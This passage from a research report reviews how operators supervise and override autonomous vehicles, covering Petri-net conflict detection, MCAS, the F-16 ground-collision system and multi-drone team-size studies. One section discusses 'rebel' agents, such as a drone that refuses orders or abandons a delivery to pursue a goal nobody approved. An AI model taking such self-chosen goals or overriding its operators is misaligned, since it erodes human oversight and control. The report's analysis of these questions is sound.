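The crew expected the helicopter to resume its flight to alpha and took its behaviour for a failure. None of the dozen or so other team members present interpreted it correctly either. The problem appears in the net as a dead transition. The software sends the message about alpha only once, so the crew's procedure can never reach the second leg. A program can search for dead transitions without information about what the legs mean, whereas a search for mismatched beliefs would need a list of every possible mismatch.

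Pizziol and colleagues suggest two fixes. Designers can prevent the software from changing legs on its own, so that both halves of the net always move together. Or they can have the software notify the crew of each change, although people may miss or misread the message. For Ressac, the ground station could also have shown the next waypoint and prompted the safety pilot to confirm it before the autopilot resumed.

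Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested whether dead transitions predict trouble for real pilots. They designed an autopilot, found three dead transitions in its net and built a 15-minute simulator flight around them. The ten pilots knew that they would face abnormal situations and had practised all three:

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Pilots who resolved it |
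|---|---|---|
| Climbed to limit its speed when the pilot wanted level flight | 9 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent to limit its speed | 9 | 1 |

The unwanted climb was the most dangerous conflict because air traffic control had told the pilots to level off to avoid another aircraft 600 feet above them. They were busy programming the autopilot, and most did not notice they were still climbing. When the autopilot disconnected, by contrast, they were already watching the altimeter. The net does not show such differences, so designers still need trials with people to find out which conflicts matter most. Pizziol and colleagues also do not guarantee that their method finds every conflict.

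### Replanning, reassigning authority and changing the display

When a conflict does arise, software can try to resolve it during the mission. Mercier and colleagues designed a controller that tries the following remedies in order:

1. It looks for a new plan that keeps both sides' goals and leaves authority as it is. If the operator takes the steering while the robot is driving to a waypoint, for example, the robot can continue once the operator releases the joystick.
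2. If no such plan exists, the controller may reassign authority. If the operator steers too close to an obstacle, the robot can take the steering until it is at a safe distance.
3. If that does not help either, the controller gives up one or more goals.

*Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, a longer account in French by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, describes a robot that gives the steering back after an emergency but keeps its new right to pre-empt the operator. This could cause another conflict, so designers should let that right expire, or at least display it. The researchers had not yet tested whether the robot could replan after an unexpected takeover, or take authority when an operator failed to act.

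Ordinary alarms add information, which is of little use to an operator whose attention is fixed elsewhere. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, therefore tested removing what the operator was staring at. When the simulated failure began, the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds, then stayed on top of the restored video for another three. The robot stood still throughout.

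| | Ordinary display (12 people) | Interrupting display (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Let the robot go home | 4 | 10 |
| Average heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats a minute | 1.6 beats a minute |
| Share of viewing time on the video | 91% | 60% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |

If the new display had made no difference, a gap as wide as the one in the first row would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Nine of the 11 looked at another part of the screen within a second of losing the video, most often at the battery gauge. The one person who kept control understood the warning but believed that the battery would last, and a better display cannot end that kind of disagreement.

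Other accounts report that 10 of 12 participants, or 9 of 11, gave up control immediately. These figures are probably compatible, since one participant took 26 seconds to hand over the robot and the researchers later excluded another because of a problem with the eye tracker.

The results are encouraging, but the test combined removing the video, showing a message and stopping the robot. A large message over a running video might have worked just as well. The 2011 paper also describes random assignment to two groups, but the 2010 paper describes two successive experiments.

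Removing the picture while someone is steering is also dangerous. Dehais and colleagues would reserve it for serious hazards in which ordinary alerts have failed. Software would then need to detect tunnelling. Tessier and Dehais combined eye and heart measurements into a warning level and reported results for two participants, one who missed the conflict and one who noticed it. Both reached the maximum level while steering, before the battery failed. On its own, such a detector might interrupt people who are merely concentrating.

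### The human's last word

Replanning and better displays will not settle every disagreement, so designers have to decide whether the operator or the machine prevails. Most let the operator overrule the machine, for good reasons. Software can deal only with situations its designers prepared for, and a person may have information the vehicle's sensors cannot supply. If someone is trapped under the fallen roof at the port, the operator may be right to sacrifice the robot. Operator control also makes it clearer who is responsible for the result.

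But operators make mistakes too. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, observe that in most studies, vehicles accepted the operator's commands without checking them. In Toulouse, nine people overruled a sensible decision by the software without realising that it had made one.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the opposite danger. Its MCAS software, which Boeing added to make the airliner handle like earlier 737s, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how this went wrong on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, when the sensor read 21 degrees too high. The pilots brought the nose back up with switches on their control columns, and about five seconds after they stopped, the software pushed it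 down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots and MCAS could each take control of the tail from the other, as in Toulouse, but here the machine was wrong. The pilots could in principle have prevailed by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had done this in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, and the crew of flight 610 never identified the problem. The ability to override a machine protects people only if the operator can work out in time what to override and how.

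### A veto for narrow emergencies

Some emergencies leave a person no time to work out what to do. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system developed by the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to prevent a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

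In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force later released cockpit footage of the incident. According to NASA's accounts of the programme, the designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to not impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. A conscious pilot can still override the system.

The F-16 system acts late and briefly, when practically every pilot would want to pull up. MCAS acted repeatedly on a single sensor's reading, and the pilots had never heard of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review of the 737 MAX describes changes that made MCAS more like the F-16 system in these respects. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it by pulling on the column.

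For an uncrewed vehicle, designers can decide when to let the machine override the operator by comparing the time available with the time a person needs. The quickest participant in Toulouse needed six seconds to resolve the conflict. A ground robot moving at 2 metres a second towards a rescuer 5 metres away would reach them in 2.5 seconds, so its guard should stop it even if the operator is pushing the joystick forward. A robot with ten minutes of battery left has time to explain the problem and let the operator decide.

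A veto also needs a safe action to fall back on and sensors good enough to justify intervening. A false alarm that stops a ground robot usually does little harm, but one that makes an aircraft climb could put it in another aircraft's path.

### Vehicles that object

A vehicle can also refuse an order and explain why, while leaving the final decision to the operator. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, by Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, lists possible grounds for refusal. For instance, the vehicle may have information the operator lacks, or the order may be unsafe, impossible with the remaining battery, or contrary to a mission limit.

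Their main example is a delivery drone that normally avoids flying over water. On the way to its destination, it meets a large fire and flies round a lake in the other direction. This uses so much fuel that it has to return straight across the water. To a distant operator who doesn't know about the fire, both the detour and the return over water look like disobedience. The drone should therefore be able to answer questions about these choices during or after the flight. It could also explain a change of route without being asked, which would give the operator a chance to correct a misunderstanding early.

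In another version, the drone finds a car crash, abandons the delivery and carries a victim to hospital. Designers can reasonably let a drone decline a task and wait, which is doing less than the operator authorised, without letting it choose new goals that use energy and airspace in ways nobody approved. Dannenhauer and colleagues present examples and open questions, not experiments, so they offer no evidence on how often such refusals would be right.

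Refusals can be wrong, so the operator needs a way to answer them, which COLA's operator lacked. A useful refusal would include the reading that caused it, such as an altitude of 40 metres where the rule requires 60. The operator could then correct the reading or insist on the order, unless a narrow veto applies.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that was picking up children on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.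 Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

Investigators have not yet determined the cause, and the account does not describe what the assistant could see. Even so, the case is evidence against treating a person's answer as final whenever a vehicle is unsure. Because waiting would have delayed the car by only a few seconds and driving on could have killed a child, one mistaken "No" should not be enough to release a vehicle from a safety stop. The software could request a second person's agreement, or check again for flashing lights and extended stop arms, before the vehicle moves.

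## How well people supervise several vehicles

The remote assistant in the Waymo incident had to answer one question about one car. An operator supervising several vehicles also has to notice which one needs attention, while the others wait. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise and to find designs that increase that number. People assigned targets or changed routes in most of these experiments and wrote constraints in only a few, so the evidence on constraints is partly indirect.

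### Estimating the size of a team

The usual estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. The largest possible team is

team size = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each vehicle can safely be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 vehicles. While one vehicle works alone for a minute, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of the other four and then return to it.

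Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, tested whether such measurements predict how well a team will perform. They had 13 people guide a simulated robot through worlds full of dead ends, and distracted them with a second robot or arithmetic problems. In one version, the user told the robot which way to turn at the next junction. In the other, the user put a marker on the map and the robot found its own way there. The researchers used the results to predict how quickly one person with three robots would collect nine goals, and then had 23 people try the task.

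The predictions were adequate except on the hardest missions, where people did much better than predicted because they found ways of coping that the model did not include. Teams generally finished sooner when more of their robots could navigate on their own. Once a robot took up more than a certain share of the operator's time, further interaction made its performance worse.

Neglect time depends on how far the operator will let a vehicle's performance slip. With a lower standard, the operator can leave each vehicle alone for longer and supervise more of them, but each one performs worse. A claim that one person can handle eight drones therefore means little without a stated standard for the drones' performance.

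### Why operators manage fewer

The estimate leaves the operator no spare time. In the example above, each vehicle takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time, so five vehicles take all of it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would allow three vehicles, since four would take 80%.

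Vehicles also have to wait. Two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time:

team size = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 15 seconds reduces the team in the example from five vehicles to three.

In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. The aircraft flew planned routes, and the operator had to change the plans when targets or threat areas changed. Each person did a quiet half-hour session with seven such events and a busy one with 13.

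| Cause of the wait | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and entering a solution | 82 s |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 s |
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 s |

Failure to notice accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quiet sessions and 72% in the busy ones. Some operators forgot a target and left an aircraft circling, and some let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to turn it. In the busy sessions, counting the waits reduced the predicted team size by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. Only three people used each display, so these percentages are rough.

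The result is fairly encouraging for constraints. A guard that treated each threat area as closed airspace could have kept the aircraft out even when the operator was looking elsewhere, though someone would still have had to enter each new area into the system promptly.

A constraint can also create a queue for the operator's attention. At the port, the operator draws the landing zone once, which takes as long for six vehicles as for 60. But if the closure leaves all six vehicles needing new instructions, and the operator takes 15 seconds to instruct each one, the last vehicle waits 75 seconds for its turn. A supervisory agent that reassigns most of them without consulting the operator would avoid the queue.

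### Approving actions or vetoing them

An early experiment compared the two main ways of keeping a person involved. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people control one, two or four simulated aircraft in a search for targets. The participants worked manually, approved each action the software proposed, or could veto actions that would otherwise go ahead. The software's advice was always right for one group and wrong 5% of the time for the other, which had not been warned of the errors.

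Approval had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This may be because an approval request makes people look at each proposal, while a veto works only if they spot the error in time. However, ratings of workload and trust also depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the advice, so approval was not simply easier.

In one version of the simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the other three, the operator gave each command. The veto version performed best on several measures, but its aircraft destroyed friendly targets more often. This suggests that a veto saves time but lets more errors through, so it suits frequent actions that are easy to undo. Requiring approval has drawbacks too, as QinetiQ's operators found when requests put them under pressure.

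Operators did worse with another version of the display that gave them more help. It highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and recommended moving a deadline to spread out the work. Operators spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and long queues formed late in the busy sessions. Accepting a recommendation sometimes removed one clash and created another. A supervisory agent that keeps proposing adjustments to constraints could take up operators' attention in the same way.

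### Plays, scripts and single tools

Operators can also save time by giving larger commands. NASA slides on the control of multiple aircraft describe a simulation that compared Playbook's plays with shorter scripts and with single tools. To mark a target with one aircraft's laser and attack it with another, the operator had to do the following:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Single tools | Arm the laser, mark the target, send its coordinates to the armed aircraft, switch aircraft, arm the missile, fire |
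| Scripts | Select the laser script, switch aircraft, arm the weapons, fire |
| Plays | Select the "Prosecute Target" play, fire |

Operators reacted fastest, were more accurate on a second task and reported a lower workload when they used plays. The play cut six steps to two and left the decision to fire with the operator. But the comparison covered a task that already had a play. When no play fits, the operator has to use single tools, perhaps without recent practice.

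Flight demonstrations followed in California. In April 2009, one operator supervised a real uncrewed helicopter, a real ground rover and two simulated aircraft. In May 2011, the team consisted of two real aircraft of different types and two simulated ones, and the plays covered scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) extended the research to several operators sharing several aircraft.

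### Adjusting an automated planner

In the experiments so far, the operator dealt with vehicles or groups one after another. An operator can instead tell a planner what matters and let the vehicles divide up the work. *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2014) studied this approach in a simulated mission to find, follow and destroy targets. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves, and the operator could change the goals they planned for.

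Human guidance improved the team's performance by up to 50%, but it did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, exact calculation. This supports the division of work used in constraint-based supervision, where people supply knowledge the planner lacks and software works out the routes.

People can also intervene too often. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013) varied how often the planner prompted operators to consider a new plan. Rapid replanning raised workload and lowered the whole team's performance. Operators who did badly tended to ignore the prompts and force new plans when they chose. Participants who played video games cooperated more with the planner and got better results.

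Each new constraint can also trigger replanning, so an operator who has three areas to close might do better to enter all three and then request one new plan, unless one of the closures is urgent.

### One commander and a hundred robots

A much larger test took place in OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme on swarms for fighting in cities. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one of the programme's systems, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two commanders who took turns directing another team's swarm at the Fort Campbell army base in November 2021.

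The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team prepared a mission plan before each shift, and the commander triggered its stages. The commander could also issue a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software select suitable vehicles. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds.

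Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable workload estimates (about 3%) were above the threshold for overload. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting its software with only 30 simulated vehicles. Technical trouble therefore caused it, not the size of the swarm. Pressure also contributed to overload. On the day important visitors watched, 16% of the estimates were above the threshold while they were there, and under 5% were after they left.

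Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots. The vehicle counts behind this need some care:

- On the visitors' day, 91 real vehicles were ready and 74 of them set off in the first 35 minutes. The total of 103 for the whole shift includes simulated vehicles, and they were not all active at once.
- The largest swarm had 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared it.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on commands.

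Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The swarm searched for printed markers that stood in for people and bombs, so nobody had to interpret unclear images. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably the largest part of the total, using an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Their figures would therefore miss short peaks in visual demand. The test shows that experts can direct a very large swarm with good software and a support crew, which is impressive, but it does not show that an ordinary operator could.

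Both commanders said that talking to other team members and picking vehicles by hand added to their workload. They picked by hand whenever they could not trust the software's choice. On one shift, a commander had to select only simulated aircraft from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A constraint that stopped real aircraft from taking off would have removed most of that burden.

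Commanders had no real way to change the prepared plans during the mission, so they responded to events by issuing new tactics. The trials therefore provide little evidence about changing a swarm's limits while it works, but they do show that such changes would depend heavily on current information. At one point, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, which one commander called "flying blind". In high winds on another day, some aircraft began falling soon after launch, and the commander could not order the rest home until data from the vehicles reached the display again.

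### Robots that work out of contact

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge was designed to make intervention difficult. Teams sent robots into tunnels, city-like underground structures and caves, where radio often failed. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the 2021 final, only one person per team could manage the robots during the 60-minute run. The robots had to find 40 objects, such as mannequins and mobile phones, and a report scored only if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports, to discourage guessing.

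The team that came third used two wheeled and two four-legged robots, each able to explore without help. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) report in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* that the supervisor made only five low-level interventions in the final run. Four robots ran for an hour, so that is one intervention per 48 minutes of robot time. Even if each had taken two minutes, the simple estimate would suggest a team of about 25. But the supervisor also had to check the robots' reports and could correct an object's type or position before submitting it. Twenty-five robots would have sent far more reports, so the work of judging pictures, rather than driving, would have limited the team's size.

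In 2019, DARPA described Arizona trials of another of its programmes, CODE, in which one mission commander gave goals to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. When communications failed, the aircraft continued towards those goals without live direction. This is good evidence of the aircraft's autonomy, but it offers less evidence of how well the commander could supervise them, because the commander could not watch or correct them during those periods.

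When a team of vehicles has good autonomy but poor communication, its operator has less need to intervene and fewer chances to do so. The operator then influences safety mainly through the constraints they set before contact is lost.

### Faulty or merely unfamiliar

When a vehicle does something odd, the operator has to decide whether to stop it. In *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2012) say the difficulty is telling aberrant behaviour from behaviour that is "optimal but quirky". At the port, an aircraft that turns away from the quay it should photograph may have a faulty compass, or it may be flying in the shelter of a warehouse to save energy, and both look the same on the map.

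A commander can often guess why a ship's captain has turned, because they share a language and much of their training, which a commander and a neural network do not. In the patrol simulation by Lange and colleagues, the network's tactics did better than the hand-written script when the team grew from seven vehicles to eleven. A commander used to the script might well have stopped the better tactics because they looked wrong. No operators took part, however, so the simulation does not show how often people would make this mistake.

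The researchers suggest several remedies. Operators can practise with the team in simulation until they know how it tends to behave. Developers can train an agent first to imitate a person and then to improve through practice. In earlier work they describe, agents trained this way did at least as well as agents trained by practice alone, and they kept recognisable quirks of their human trainers. Developers can also divide the software into layers and allow learning in only some of them.

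Constraints give the operator more time to decide whether to interrupt a vehicle. If a guard keeps the aircraft inside its airspace and sends it home with enough charge, the operator can watch an odd manoeuvre for another minute before deciding. Without those limits, the safest response to anything unfamiliar is to interrupt it, and the team then loses tactics that people would not have thought of.

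The opposite error is to trust the machine too much. Complacent operators fail to notice a malfunction. Operators with automation bias follow bad advice, or do nothing because the software has not prompted them to act. Adding a person to a good automated system can make its results worse. Lange and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which software alone diagnosed psychological conditions more accurately than clinicians who used it as an aid.

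Over-reliance on automation has killed people. In March and April 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen. In its review, the US Defense Science Board (2005) observed that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. An operator is a weak safeguard when they have only seconds to reject a launch and have rarely seen the software make a mistake.

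### Teams that grow and shrink

The number of vehicles often changes during a mission, as some fail and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how these changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7.

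People tended to rate the work as harder when the number had fallen by two since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same, and as easier when it had risen by two. Neither change had much effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight, the difference in workload ratings largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier effort persists after a small reduction, while a large change resets the viewer's state of mind. They recommend adding vehicles gradually. A simpler explanation for the results with small changes is that people based each rating partly on the one before. The advice also fits poorly with using accuracy to measure workload, since people missed more at the jumps but felt no extra strain.

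The researchers acknowledge that software could itself detect a missing drone, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems. The practical lesson is modest: a supervisory agent should avoid handing an operator eight more vehicles at once, and it shouldn't rely on operators to report when they have too many.

### Civil drones

In the United States, a federal rule, 14 CFR 107.35, forbids civil operators to fly more than one drone at a time. ASSURE (2021), an alliance of universities that does research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists parcel delivery, farming, firefighting and infrastructure inspection among the uses that the rule limits.

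The FAA can waive the rule for an applicant who shows that the operation will be safe. It has issued waivers for light shows in which one pilot launches hundreds of drones, and others that allow one pilot to fly up to four. The difference makes sense because drones in a light show follow fixed paths over a closed area, so the pilot rarely needs to attend to any one of them. Drones that respond to emergencies or inspect damage encounter new situations, and each may need a separate decision. A legal limit based only on the number of aircraft would therefore be too strict for light shows or too lax for emergencies.

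NASA leads a working group on such operations, which specialists write as *m*:*N* because *m* people share *N* aircraft. NASA's slides, which include plans for 2020 and 2021, list an initial goal of 1:4 for small delivery drones and a long-term goal of 4:400. At 4:400 there are 100 drones per person, but vehicles should wait less than if four operators each supervised their own 100, because when one person is busy, another can take the next problem.

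Sharing also takes effort. When the two OFFSET commanders directed the largest swarm together, one found the work easier and never crossed the overload threshold. The other, whom the researchers did not measure, felt busier, partly because they had to explain actions that might affect their colleague's half of the town. NASA's plans for studying *m*:*N* therefore include the timing of demands as well as neglect time and the time needed to help each aircraft. Its approach also uses working agreements, which specify in advance whether software acts and informs the operator, acts unless vetoed, or offers a choice.

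Language models could change the calculation again. Suppose that typing a sentence reduces interaction time from 15 seconds to five. If each vehicle can safely be neglected for 60 seconds, the estimated team grows from five vehicles to 13. But if the operator needs another ten seconds to check the model's interpretation, the estimate returns to five. COLA's flights were too few to show which estimate is more accurate.

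The most promising use may be choosing vehicles, which added to the workload of both OFFSET commanders. An instruction such as "use any six aircraft with more than half their battery, but none of the real ones" would spare the operator from picking vehicles by hand. The software would be worth using only if it showed the six it had chosen in a form the operator could check at a glance.
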